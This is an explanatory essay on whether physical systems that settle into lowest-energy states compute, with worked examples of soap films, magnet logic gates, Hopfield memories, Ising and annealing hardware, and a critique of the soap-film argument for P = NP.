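# Does a physical system compute when it settles into its lowest-energy state?

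## What is in dispute when a soap film or a magnet is said to compute?

A soap film is a thin sheet of soapy water that shrinks to as small an area as its surroundings allow. This makes it a crude tool for finding a short network of lines that joins a set of points. Someone fixes a few pegs upright between two parallel glass plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out. A film now joins the pegs. Seen through the glass, it forms straight lines that run from the pegs to a few junctions, where three lines meet at angles of 120 degrees. Because the gap between the plates is the same everywhere, the film's area depends only on the total length of these lines, so the network gets shorter as the film shrinks.

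The mathematicians Richard Courant and Herbert Robbins discussed the soap film as an "analogue method" for finding the shortest network that joins a given set of points, as ThatsMaths' *The Steiner Minimal Tree* (2015) recounts. Geometers call this the Steiner problem, and Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) also call it the motorway problem in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*. For four towns at the corners of a one-kilometre square, roads along three of the sides total 3 kilometres, while the shortest network, which has two junctions inside the square, totals about 2.73. A person can check every layout for four towns, but the number of ways to arrange the junctions grows so fast that checking them one by one is hopeless for forty. Garey, Graham and Johnson proved that the problem is NP-hard, as the computer scientist Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical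 Reality*. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, took dipping pegs in soapy water to be a fast solution to the hard problem of finding the shortest network, while Aaronson dipped pegs of his own and did not always get the shortest network. More experiments can settle that disagreement, because it is about how soap films behave. The dispute over the word "compute" is different, because two people can agree about the film's shape, its length and every step by which it formed, and still disagree about whether it computed anything.

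### Settling into a low-energy state

Physicists describe settling with an energy function, a rule that assigns a number, the energy, to each possible state of a system. For the film, a state is a shape, and the energy is proportional to the length of the lines. For a group of tiny magnets that can each point up or down, a state is a list of ups and downs, and the energy depends on which pairs of magnets point the same way.

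A system relaxes when it loses energy to its surroundings and settles. This is usually pictured as a ball on hilly ground, where each spot stands for a state of the system and the height there stands for its energy. The ball rolls downhill, friction turns its motion into heat, and it comes to rest in a valley. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) describes how the physicist John Hopfield applied this picture to a network of simple units that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy, work that won him a share of that year's Nobel Prize.

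The ball stops in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. To reach a deeper one it would first have to climb, so it stays where it is unless something pushes it. A state with lower energy than every nearby state is a local minimum. A state with the lowest possible energy is a minimum-energy state, or ground state, and a system can have more than one. The square of towns has two, because rotating the shortest network by 90 degrees gives a different network of the same length.

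The same thing happens with soap films. If four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 5 centimetres wide and 4 high, the shortest network joining them has a horizontal strut in the middle with two arms at each end, and measures about 11.9 centimetres. If the pegs are then moved slowly until the rectangle is 4 wide and 5 high, the shortest network has an upright strut, but ThatsMaths describes how a film distorted in this way keeps its old form, which now measures about 12.7 centimetres. To reach the shorter network, the horizontal strut would have to shrink to nothing, leaving a plain cross of 12.8 centimetres, and then grow again upright. The film would first have to lengthen by a millimetre or so, and that is enough to hold it in place. Heat jostles every real system and can occasionally push one over a low energy barrier, but a high barrier can trap a system for longer than anyone will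 wait.

### Computation on paper and computation in things

An abstract computation is a mathematically defined procedure or function from inputs to outputs, considered apart from any physical machine. Examples include long division and Turing machines, which are imaginary devices, defined by Alan Turing in the 1930s, that rewrite symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. A physical computation is a process in a real system that carries out an abstract computation, as a pocket calculator does when it adds.

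It is hard to say how a calculator can carry out addition, because addition has no weight or location and cannot push electrons around a circuit. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) call it a category error even to look for causes running between the abstract and the physical. Yet a calculator has some relation to addition that a brick does not. Philosophers call this relation implementation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the question of how a concrete thing can implement a computation at all the "problem of computational implementation".

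Most attempts at a solution start from a mapping, a rule that pairs physical states with the states of an abstract computation. The philosopher Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, borrows an example from Ned Block in which 4 volts counts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0. If the abstract procedure turns a 1 into a 0, a circuit at 4 volts must go to 7. As Block stressed, nothing about 4 volts makes it a 1; an engineer chose the pairing. With the soap film, each peg is paired with a town and each line of film with a road. Placing the pegs encodes the problem in a physical state, and tracing the lines through the glass decodes the answer.

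Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, separate constructed from non-constructed computers. The designers of a constructed computer fix its decoding, the mapping from physical states to computational ones, before the machine runs. For non-constructed computers such as brains, cells and ant colonies, a scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. Wolpert and Korbel acknowledge that the line is blurry, and the soap film is a borderline case, because a person decided where the pegs go and how to read the lines, but nobody designed the behaviour of soap. They also argue that many systems, built or natural, have infinitely many possible decodings, each of which makes the same physical process a different computation.

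A physical system can be simulated on a computer without itself computing. When hydrologists simulate a river, it is the computer that computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about rocks, ecosystems and planetary systems: a program may track their behaviour closely, but it does not follow that they run programs. Searle grants that a computer could simulate the workings of a brain, as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, but he holds that this leaves open whether the brain is itself a computer. People also make the reverse mistake of treating a simulation as the thing it simulates. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, point out that a weather model that forecasts a storm correctly is not a storm. Even scientists use the word "compute" loosely. The online notebook *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022) opens by admitting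 a taste for calling physical processes computations very freely, then immediately concedes that it sounds odd to say the planets compute their orbits.

The film differs from the river in how people use it. Horsman and colleagues distinguish modelling, which goes from a physical thing to an abstract description of it, from instantiation, which goes from something abstract to a physical thing that matches it. The hydrologist has a river and wants equations that a computer can use to simulate it. The person with the glass plates has a problem on paper and wants an object that will stand in for it, so the film takes the computer's role. People who say that the film computes usually have this difference in mind, but their opponents ask whether it changes anything about the film.

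### Three answers

Horsman and colleagues hold that computing means using a physical system to solve an abstract problem. A user sets up the system to represent the problem, lets it run, and reads off the result instead of working it out on paper. In their view, the user need not be human or conscious, but without a user the system is not computing.

On a more generous view, a system carries out a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the states of the computation so that the two sequences match. This holds whether or not anybody uses the computation or has ever thought of the mapping. Hilary Putnam gave an influential early version of this view in the 1960s.

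Others think physical facts determine whether a system computes, but they require more than a description that happens to fit. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, requires the system's causal structure to mirror the formal structure of the computation. Each physical state must reliably bring about the right successor. This must hold for every transition in the computation, including those the system never goes through. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, asks for physical states that fall into well-separated groups, with transitions between the groups that survive noise. Other philosophers require that the system have the function of computing, or that its states carry the right amount of information. All of them expect an answer that does not depend on anyone's interests.

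Suppose an engineer dips the plates in soap solution to plan a cable route, then a child dips the same plates to look at the colours, and the same film forms. If computing depends on how a system is used, the engineer's film computed and the child's did not. If a system computes whenever a computational description fits it, both films computed. If computing requires meeting an objective physical condition, either both films computed or neither did, and we have to examine the physics to find out which.

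### Why anyone minds

Whether brains compute matters much more than whether soap films do, because a large part of cognitive science explains what people see, remember and decide by the computations their brains perform. Searle asks what sort of claim "the brain computes" is. People discovered that hearts pump blood and that green leaves photosynthesize; nobody made these things true by choosing to describe hearts and leaves in a certain way. If an objective condition determines what computes, investigators could likewise discover that the brain computes, or that it doesn't.

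If any fitting description is enough to make a system compute, and fitting descriptions are easy to find, then the claim that it computes is trivial. Searle's example is the wall behind his back, which contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, an old word-processing program. Computing in this sense does not make a brain more interesting. The philosopher Egan argues that if every physical system implements every computation, then a computational "explanation" of thought explains nothing. Searle's final position is different. He thinks that people assign computational states to physical systems from outside, which would make "the brain computes" a convention, as a river is a border only because people treat it as one.

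Chalmers readily accepts part of this. On his account every physical system implements some computation, including a digestive system. But the computation is not what makes a process digestion, since a desktop machine could implement the same one and digest nothing. Computational functionalism makes a much stronger claim about minds, that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in implementing the right computation. This requires a notion of implementation that does not depend on the observer, and whether there is one was still disputed in 2026. Bishop and Nasuto argue that every attribution of computation rests on choices about where a system ends and which of its states to count, and that the physical facts do not settle those choices. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that symbols assigned from outside are relative to an observer, but argues that a system also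 has a computational structure of its own that is not.

Four systems make good test cases because they differ in who built them and in who, if anybody, uses them. A soap film settles naturally, but a person chooses the problem it is used to solve. The three-magnet gate is entirely artificial. *Non-perturbative k-body to two-body commuting conversion Hamiltonians* (2008) describes the idea. Each magnet can point up, read as 1, or down, read as 0, and the forces on and between the magnets are chosen so that the lowest-energy states are exactly the rows of the truth table for AND, in which the third magnet is 1 if the other two are both 1 and 0 otherwise. *Ground State Spin Logic* (2012) joins such gates into circuits that add.

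A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact, low-energy shape, and the organism depends on its folding into the right one. No one designed the protein, and no one reads off a result. Horsman and colleagues begin with disputed cases of computation, including a protein folding, a dog catching a stick and a stone sitting on the floor.

The brain is the case most participants care about, but it fits least neatly with the other three because it is not obvious that a brain settles at all. Hopfield's network, a model with brain-like parts, does settle. It goes through its units one at a time and changes a unit whenever the change lowers the energy, until no change lowers it further. A living brain burns fuel constantly and never comes to rest like a ball in a valley.

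## How can a system solve a problem by settling into its lowest energy?

A system can solve a problem by settling if its lowest-energy state represents the answer. The designer has to write an energy function that gives the answer the lowest energy, without already knowing the answer. A single logic gate is small enough to show in full how this works.

### A gate made of three magnets

Call the magnets of the AND gate x, y and z, with 0 for down and 1 for up. Their energy is

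E = xy − 2(x + y)z + 3z

Each term stands for something an engineer can build. A magnetic field on z makes it cost 3 units of energy for z to point up. Couplings between z and the other two magnets give back 2 units for each of x and y that points up along with z. A weaker coupling between x and y costs 1 unit when both of them point up. The eight possible states then have these energies:

| x | y | z | Energy | Is z the AND of x and y? |
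|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no |

To use the gate, an engineer holds x and y fixed with strong outside fields and leaves z free to flip. Turning z from 0 to 1 changes the energy by 3 − 2(x + y). This would raise the energy by 3 if both inputs are 0 and by 1 if only one of them is 1, so in these cases z settles at 0. If both inputs are 1, it would lower the energy by 1, so z settles at 1.

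The coupling between x and y doesn't affect z while the engineer holds x and y fixed, because it adds the same energy whichever way z points. It matters when all three magnets are free, because without it the state 1, 1, 1 would have an energy of −1, and the magnets would settle there rather than in any of the other three correct rows. Nothing in the formula makes x and y the inputs, so an engineer could just as well hold z fixed and let x and y settle.

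Heat sometimes flips z into the wrong state. Once a system has reached equilibrium with its surroundings, the chance of finding it in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature in the same units as the energy. With x = y = 1, the right state has energy 0 and the wrong one has energy 1, so the chance of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)). That is about 98% at T = 0.25 and 73% at T = 1, and it falls towards 50% as the gate gets hotter. With x = y = 0, the energy gap is 3, and the gate is right about 95% of the time even at T = 1. Only the ratio of energy to temperature matters, so a designer can make the gate more reliable by cooling it or by making every field and coupling stronger by the same factor.

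### From one gate to a circuit

Gates become useful when they are combined, and we combine them by adding their energy functions. Suppose that z, the output of the first gate, is also an input to a second gate, which takes the AND of z and a fourth magnet, w, and puts the result in a fifth, v. Neither gate's energy can go below 0, so the sum is 0 only when both gates are correct. The designer needs to know only the truth table of each gate. The lowest-energy state of the whole system contains the final output, so the designer does not have to work it out beforehand.

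Unlike transistors, magnets exert forces on each other in both directions. Suppose someone holds x, y and w at 1 while z and v start at 0. If z flips up, the energy of the first gate falls by 1, but the energy of the second rises by 1, because z and w are now both up while v is still down. The two changes cancel, so z flips only when heat jostles it. Once z is up, v flips too and the energy drops to 0. Doubling the strength of the first gate fixes this, because z's flip then lowers the total energy. Errors caused by heat also accumulate along a chain. For two gates of equal strength with every input at 1, the chance that both are right is the square of the chance for one, or 96% at T = 0.25. All the gates in a chain of ten are right only 83% of the time.

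Whitfield, Faccin and Biamonte work out the general construction in *Ground State Spin Logic*. They set the inputs with another energy term, which adds 1 unit for each input magnet that points the wrong way, and they let one magnet serve as an input to as many gates as necessary. Some gates need a spare magnet, including XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Any energy built from single magnets and pairs has the same average over the four correct rows of the XOR table as over the four wrong ones, so the correct rows cannot all have less energy than the wrong ones. With a fourth magnet, which is neither input nor output, they can. Adding two binary digits takes an XOR for the sum and an AND for the carry, which together need five magnets when they share inputs. Their circuit for adding two four-digit binary numbers has 32 magnets and 65 couplings.

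### Problems written as magnets

Many problems can be written directly as an energy function, without first being translated into logic gates. Physicists call an energy made of single-magnet and pairwise terms an Ising model, and they usually label each magnet's two directions +1 and −1. *Ising formulations of many NP problems* (Lucas, 2013) gives such energy functions for many hard problems, using a number of magnets that grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size.

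One of his simplest cases is dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets a magnet, which points to +1 if the number goes into one group and to −1 if it goes into the other. Multiplying each number by its magnet's direction and adding the results gives the difference between the two sums, and the energy is the square of that difference. Multiplying out the square leaves only a constant and pairwise terms, and each pair of magnets has a lower energy when the two point in opposite directions. For 4, 3, 2 and 1, the lowest energy is 0, with 4 and 1 in one group and 3 and 2 in the other. Reversing every magnet gives the same split with the groups swapped, so there are two ground states. For 4, 3 and 2, the lowest energy is 1, so no equal split exists, and the ground state gives the most nearly equal one, with sums of 4 and 5.

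Max-Cut, a standard test for machines that settle, translates into energy even more directly. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run from one group to the other. Each link becomes a coupling whose energy is lower when the magnets at its ends point in opposite directions. If three points are all linked to one another, at most two of the three links can run between the groups, and the six arrangements that achieve two are all ground states. If the problem also has a rule, such as that the groups must be equal in size, the designer adds a penalty that is 0 when the rule holds and raises the energy when it does not. Lucas calculates how large the penalty has to be, because if it is too small the lowest-energy state may break the rule.

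Pairwise energies cannot express everything directly, as XOR shows. Another example is a puzzle posed by the mathematician John Conway, which asks whether there is a network of 99 points, each with 14 links, in which any two linked points have exactly one neighbour in common and any two unlinked points have exactly two. In *Strongly Regular Graph Construction via Quadratic Binary Optimization*, Osorio, Andagana and colleagues (2026) represent each possible link with a magnet, which takes 4,851 magnets. They prove that no pairwise energy over those magnets alone can have exactly the right networks as its ground states. They therefore add magnets, each tied to two others by the AND energy in the table above so that it stands for their product, which brings the total to roughly 470,000.

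Writing a problem as an Ising model, a model of interacting magnets, does not make it easy to solve, because finding the model's ground state is NP-hard in general. Whether a particular physical system reaches its ground state is a separate question.

### The soap film on a square

A soap film gives the same kind of answer without anyone having to design its energy function. Suppose four pegs stand at the corners of a square with sides of 1, and consider networks with a horizontal strut in the middle and two arms at each end. If d is the distance from each junction to the nearest vertical side, the four arms have a total length of 4√(d² + ¼) and the strut has a length of 1 − 2d. At d = 0, the network is an H of length 3. At d = ½, the strut disappears, leaving two crossed diagonals with a total length of about 2.83. The shortest network has d = 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, and a length of 1 +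 √3, or about 2.73.

The film reaches this value of d through a balance of forces. Every line of film pulls on a junction equally hard. When a junction is too close to the side of the square, its two arms point in nearly opposite directions and their pulls almost cancel, so the strut pulls it inwards. When it is too close to the centre, the arms together pull harder than the strut and draw it back. The pulls balance only when the three lines are 120 degrees apart, and every movement towards that balance shortens the network. Each junction responds only to the lines that meet there, not to the total length of the network.

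The square has two shortest networks because the crossed diagonals can open into either a horizontal strut or a vertical one. *Sliding almost minimal sets and the Plateau problem* (2018) uses the square to show that a symmetrical problem can have solutions that are less symmetrical than the problem itself. Something outside the problem has to determine which network forms. In experiments with six pegs, Dutta and colleagues found that drawing the plates out of the soap solution in a particular way usually produced a particular network.

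Changing the shape of the glass is another way to change the problem. *Solving the brachistochrone and other variational problems with soap films* (2010) describes a film between a flat surface and a curved one, separated by a gap proportional to 1/√y, where y is the distance from a fixed line. The shape comes from a classic problem, which is to find the path down which a bead slides from one point to another in the least time. A bead that has dropped a distance y from rest has a speed proportional to √y, so the time it spends on a short piece of path is proportional to the length of that piece divided by √y. The area of film above the piece is proportional to the same quantity, so the film with the least area traces the path of least time. This path is a cycloid, the curve drawn by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. A photographed film fitted the cycloid very well.

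### A memory that repairs itself

In the gate and the film, the problem is specified by the parts that stay fixed during settling, such as the magnets an engineer holds or the pegs and plates. In Hopfield's network, the problem is a damaged copy of a pattern, which is used as the starting state. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a memory that retrieves a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)".

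Three units, each either +1 or −1, are enough to show the mechanism. The pattern to store is (+1, +1, −1). The storage rule sets the connection between two units to +1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they differ. The connection between units 1 and 2 is therefore +1, and their connections to unit 3 are both −1. In any state, a pair adds −1 to the energy if its units agree and their connection is +1, or if they differ and their connection is −1. Otherwise it adds +1. All three pairs add −1 in the stored pattern, so its energy is −3.

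Flipping unit 1 damages the memory, giving (−1, +1, −1). Two of the three pairs are now wrong, and the energy is +1. To settle, each unit in turn adds up the states of the other two, each multiplied by its connection, and takes the sign of the result. For unit 1 the sum is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = +2, so it returns to +1 and the energy drops back to −3. For units 2 and 3 the sum is 0, which leaves them unchanged, so the order of the updates doesn't matter here. If two units are flipped, the network settles into the pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, +1), which also has an energy of −3 and is always stored along with the pattern.

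Hopfield stored several patterns in a network by adding together the connections for each one. As long as each connection is the same in both directions, no update can raise the energy, so the network must eventually stop changing. In his simulations of a 100-unit network, recall was nearly always exact with 5 random patterns, but with 15, about half the patterns drifted into quite different states. A 30-unit network storing 5 patterns settled into the nearest one more than 90% of the time when it started with up to 5 units wrong. About 10% of the runs from random starting states ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

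Unlike with the gate and the film, the right answer here is the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. The energy is also different, because Hopfield ran his simulations on a digital computer, and the falling energy was a number calculated from the pattern, not heat that the computer was losing. He thought any physical system that settles into one of many locally stable states could count as a memory of this kind, and that it would be a useful one if someone could readily choose those states. Biologists have since used the model for other purposes. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use in studying how cells take on specialised types and how molecules assemble themselves.

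### Machines built to settle

Engineers now build hardware that works in these ways. In D-Wave's *AND Gate*, a tutorial from a maker of quantum annealers, a programmer loads the energy function xy − 2(x + y)z + 3z onto a chip with more than 5,000 qubits, which take the place of the magnets. The programmer does this by setting a bias on each qubit and a coupling strength between pairs. Lucas explains that such a machine starts with an energy function whose ground state is easy to prepare and gradually changes it into the one that encodes the problem. In theory, a perfectly isolated system stays in its ground state throughout if the change is slow enough, but for hard problems the time required typically grows exponentially with problem size. At the end, the machine reads each qubit as a 0 or a 1.

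The tutorial leaves all three variables free and runs the gate 5,000 times. In 4,997 of the runs the qubits ended in a correct row of the AND table, but not equally often in each row. The row 0, 1, 0 came up 1,812 times and the row 1, 0, 0 only 646 times. At equilibrium, states of equal energy are equally likely, so each row would have come up about 1,250 times. Each qubit connects to only a few others. Where no single qubit connects to both x and y, the programmer represents z by a chain of two strongly coupled qubits. With the usual chain strength, 16 of 5,000 runs gave a wrong row. When the tutorial weakened the chain, the two halves of z often disagreed and 1,560 runs were wrong.

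Sevenants, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues (2026) replaced the magnets with up to 110,889 spots of light (*Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine…*). A camera photographs all the spots at once. A digital processor calculates a feedback signal for each spot from its brightness and the brightness of the spots coupled to it, and a light modulator uses the signal to adjust the spot's brightness for the next photograph. The spots start out nearly alike, then split into bright ones, read as +1, and dark ones, read as −1. On a 10-by-10 grid in which neighbours have lower energy when they differ, the spots formed a perfect chequerboard after 17 rounds.

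Larger grids, up to 10,000 spots, also reached the exact ground state. With 110,889 spots, the machine recovered about 86% of the ground-state energy, because patches of chequerboard formed out of step with one another and the boundaries between them disappeared slowly. On a Max-Cut test with 800 points, it averaged 99.43% of the best cut on record. These are good results for off-the-shelf parts, but the couplings exist only as numbers in the processor, which does the calculations in every round. The lamp stays on throughout, so the falling Ising energy is again a calculated number, not energy leaving the apparatus.

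A chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University runs that feedback loop between variables in analogue circuitry. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) reports that the chip has 96 connected variables, runs at room temperature and solved instances of Max-Cut with no digital processor stepping through the calculation. It uses memristors, components that keep the electrical resistance engineers set. The headline speed of one microsecond comes from a simulation of a larger circuit, not from the chip.

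Microsoft's Analog Optical Computer uses one machine for both optimisation and artificial intelligence. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), its designers explain that light does the linear part of the calculation and analogue electronics do the rest. *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (2026) reports that the current version has 16 optical channels and 256 weights, and that light takes about 20 nanoseconds for each pass. When the machine runs a neural network, the data enter the loop as a constant input, and the signal circulates until it stops changing, which takes about nine rounds. The result is read from this steady state, which need not be the lowest point of any energy function. Hopfield's guarantee that the energy never rises requires connections that are the same in both directions, which a trained network may not have.

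Thermodynamic computers rely most on physics because they use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. For example, a spring of stiffness 4 pulled with a force of 12 comes to rest at a stretch of 3, so settling has divided 12 by 4. Heat makes the stretch wobble around 3, and the variance of the wobble is the temperature divided by the stiffness, so dividing the measured variance by the temperature gives 1/4. Many springs coupled together can solve systems of equations in the same way. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) notes that such machines can invert matrices, which amounts to measuring the wobble of many coupled springs at once.

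Other thermodynamic machines use elements that flip randomly between two states, with odds that depend on their neighbours. *Z1T* (2026) describes Extropic's Z1 chip, in which each element has 16 adjustable couplings. Extropic reads out averages over many flips, not a single final state, and puts the energy saving over graphics processors at more than a hundredfold for models resembling those behind chatbots. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) explains how to program such devices, though it demonstrates this only in software. The programmer fixes some variables, and the rest settle into random samples with probabilities determined by the energy function. For example, at T = 1 with both inputs at 1, the three-magnet gate outputs 1 about 73% of the time. An AND gate should always output 1 for those inputs, but the same behaviour is correct for a program meant to output 1 with a probability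 of 73%.

These machines must reach equilibrium before their readings are meaningful, and the wait can vary by orders of magnitude with the settings, according to *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) proposes shortening this wait by using an ordinary digital processor to calculate a good starting state, which the operator loads into the oscillators before they relax.

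## Do such systems really reach the lowest energy, and does it matter if they do not?

Small systems often reach their lowest energy, but larger ones often get stuck above it. Even when the right answer has the lowest energy, a system is not guaranteed to settle there. Bringsjord and Taylor overlooked this when they argued from the behavior of soap films that P = NP, a major open question in mathematics.

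### From soapy water to P = NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed split by adding up each group. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Whether P = NP is still an open question, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles it.

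Aaronson reduces their argument to four premises. First, finding the shortest network that joins a set of points is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Second, soap films find the shortest network in polynomial time. Third, classical physics is enough to describe how soap films settle. Fourth, a Turing machine can simulate classical physics with at most a polynomial slowdown. If all four are true, an ordinary computer could solve any problem in NP quickly by simulating a soap film.

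The logic is sound, so the argument succeeds only if its premises are true. To support the premise about simulation, *P=NP* relies on "digital physics", the view that the universe is at bottom a vast computer. Bringsjord and Taylor argue that readers who reject that view for quantum phenomena should still accept it for nails in a bucket of soapy water, because nothing could be more ordinary. They add that if P ≠ NP, some natural processes must be beyond the reach of any Turing machine.

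The false premise is that the film finds the shortest network quickly. Bringsjord and Taylor counted the steps needed to build the frame, which grow in proportion to the number of pins, plus two for dipping and withdrawing it. They did not count the time the film takes to settle. Their source for the claim that it settles into the shortest network is a 1998 paper on single-electron logic circuits.

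They expected some readers to doubt that a film could find the shortest network for ever more pins, and they answered with an induction that fails at the fourth pin. They argued that if the film finds the shortest network for some number of pins, it is hard to see how it could fail with one more, since the same physics is at work. But that physics only balances the forces at each junction. With three thin pins, only one network is balanced, so it is also the shortest. With four pins, two networks of different lengths can both be balanced, so a film on a distorted rectangle can keep the longer one. The number of candidates then grows rapidly. If every pin ends a single line, there are 3 ways to connect four pins through junctions, 105 ways for six and about 2 million for ten, though many of them cannot form for a given placement of the pins.

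*P=NP* falls back on the claim that even if the film fails at some number of pins, it is physically possible for it to succeed. Aaronson answers people who defend the film "in principle". If that means obeying the equations of classical physics, he says, the claim is false. A rock in a mountain crevice would have less energy at the foot of the mountain, but it stays where it is because it would have to roll uphill first.

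### Dipping the plates

A poster in an online discussion of the paper offered a bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which a soap film did not form the shortest network. Aaronson could not find one, so he ran the experiment himself. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, cut thin copper rods into one-inch pegs, attached them with suction cups and dipped the assembly. He took his layouts of 3 to 7 pegs from a public library of test problems.

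With 3 or 4 pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did so less reliably with more pegs. The same pegs could give entirely different networks on different dips, and some films left a peg out. Sometimes a film started in a poor shape and slowly relaxed into a better one, which could take around ten seconds even with 4 or 5 pegs. Some films also contained small triangles with a junction at each corner. No shortest network can contain a loop, because removing one side of it leaves everything connected and makes the network shorter.

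Aaronson doesn't report how often the film failed. He concedes that a defender could blame some of the failures on badly placed pegs or his own handling, but one failure was enough to win the bet.

Dutta and colleagues used a more regular set-up, with six pins at the corners of a hexagon, one inch apart, between plates one centimetre apart. The shortest network for a regular hexagon has no junctions and consists of five of the six sides, so its length is 5 if each side is 1. With pins 0.32 millimetres across, they saw three films, with lengths of 5, about 5.20 and about 5.29. With pins of 0.80 millimetres, the most common film was about 5.36 long, 7% more than the minimum, and another of about 5.58 occasionally formed. With pins several millimetres thick, some films began to run straight from pin to pin, and some of these had a total length of 6. They describe the frequencies only in words,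 but longer networks clearly formed more easily as the pins got thicker.

The thickness of the pins matters because it can keep two lines of film apart. Lines that meet at a point at an angle of less than 120 degrees can shorten by merging near it. Around a thick pin, they can attach at different places and never touch. Dutta and colleagues suspect that this keeps the 5.58 film stable, since a very slight disturbance at one pin turns it into the 5.29 film. So some of these films did settle into local minima, but the pins had altered the energy function, and the fault lay partly in how the problem was encoded.

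Aaronson's triangles probably have a similar explanation. Dutta and colleagues never saw a loop when they drew the plates gently out of a solution without bubbles. The sides of a triangle must bulge to meet at 120 degrees, because the angles of a straight-sided triangle add up to only 180 degrees. Trapped air can make them bulge, but then the energy no longer depends on length alone.

One remedy is to dip many times and keep the shortest film. If one dip in a hundred gives the shortest network, a few hundred dips will almost certainly produce it. But if the chance halved with each extra peg, twenty more pegs would multiply the number of dips needed by about a million. It is also hard to know when to stop. A search for a way to divide numbers into two groups with equal sums can stop once the energy reaches 0, but neither a film of length 5.36 nor one of length 5 shows whether a shorter one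 exists.

### Why cold magnets stay wrong

Six magnets in two groups of three are enough to show that magnets get stuck in the same way. Each pair within a group has an energy of −1 if the two magnets point in the same direction and +1 if they point in opposite directions. One magnet in the first group is also coupled to one in the second, with the same energies. The lowest total energy is −7, when all six point in the same direction.

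Suppose the first group points up and the second points down. Only the link between the groups is wrong, so the energy is −5, and flipping any single magnet raises it. The easiest way to reach the lowest energy is to flip the second group one magnet at a time, starting with the linked one. The first flip raises the energy to −3, the second leaves it there, and the third lowers it to −7.

Heat has to supply 2 units of energy to get the system over this barrier, and the typical wait is roughly proportional to e^(2/T). That factor is about 7 at T = 1, about 3,000 at T = 0.25 and about 500 million at T = 0.1. Cooling makes a system more reliable once it is in equilibrium, as it did with the AND gate, but the system takes longer to get there. The barrier also grows with the size of the groups. With ten magnets in each group instead of three, all coupled to one another, the barrier is 48 units,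 and the wait grows by a factor of about 7 × 10^20 even at T = 1.

The usual compromise is annealing, which means starting hot, when barriers hardly matter, and cooling slowly. Simulated annealing is a computer program that imitates this process. Slow cooling helps a great deal with well-behaved systems like the six magnets, but much less with a spin glass. This is a magnetic material in which some pairs favour agreement and others disagreement, in no regular pattern. The couplings conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all, and a vast number of arrangements have nearly the lowest energy. As the material cools, each region settles into its own low-energy arrangement, and removing a mismatch between two regions can mean turning over an entire region against its own couplings.

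Aaronson argues that spin glasses are no more of a shortcut to solving hard problems than soap films are, because both have local minima and can take a long time to relax. He thinks natural proteins mostly avoid these difficulties because evolution favoured chains that fold reliably, an advantage that an artificial protein built to encode a hard problem would lack.

### Quantum annealers and the shrinking gap

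To stay in the ground state, a quantum annealer has to change its energy function slowly. The time required grows as one over the square of the smallest gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies at any point during the run, so halving that gap quadruples the time.

The gap can collapse even when the problem is trivial, as van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani showed in *How Powerful is Adiabatic Quantum Computation?* They begin with a string of n bits whose energy is the number of 1s in it. The ground state is all 0s, the smallest gap is about 0.71 however long the string is, and the time required does not grow with n. Then they change one energy, giving the string of all 1s an energy of −1 instead of n. This string is now the ground state, but from almost every other string, lowering the energy one flip at a time still leads to all 0s. With 20 bits, only 20 of about a million strings are one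 flip away from the new ground state.

In this altered problem, the smallest gap shrinks at least as fast as n/√(2ⁿ), so the time grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n². Going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies this lower bound by about 280 trillion. But the energy depends only on how many 1s a string contains, so an ordinary program can find the lowest energy in n + 1 steps by trying one string with no 1s, one with a single 1, and so on up to n.

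Quantum settling can also be faster than ordinary methods. Van Dam and colleagues show that the same method can find one marked string among N in about √N steps, while an ordinary search needs a number proportional to N. To get this speed, the operator must slow down only while the gap is small. Aaronson describes later work by Reichardt on problems that the quantum method solves in polynomial time but simulated annealing solves only in exponential time, because a narrow obstacle lies on the way to the minimum. Simulated annealing is only one ordinary method, however, and van Dam and colleagues left open whether some other ordinary method could always match the quantum method's speed.

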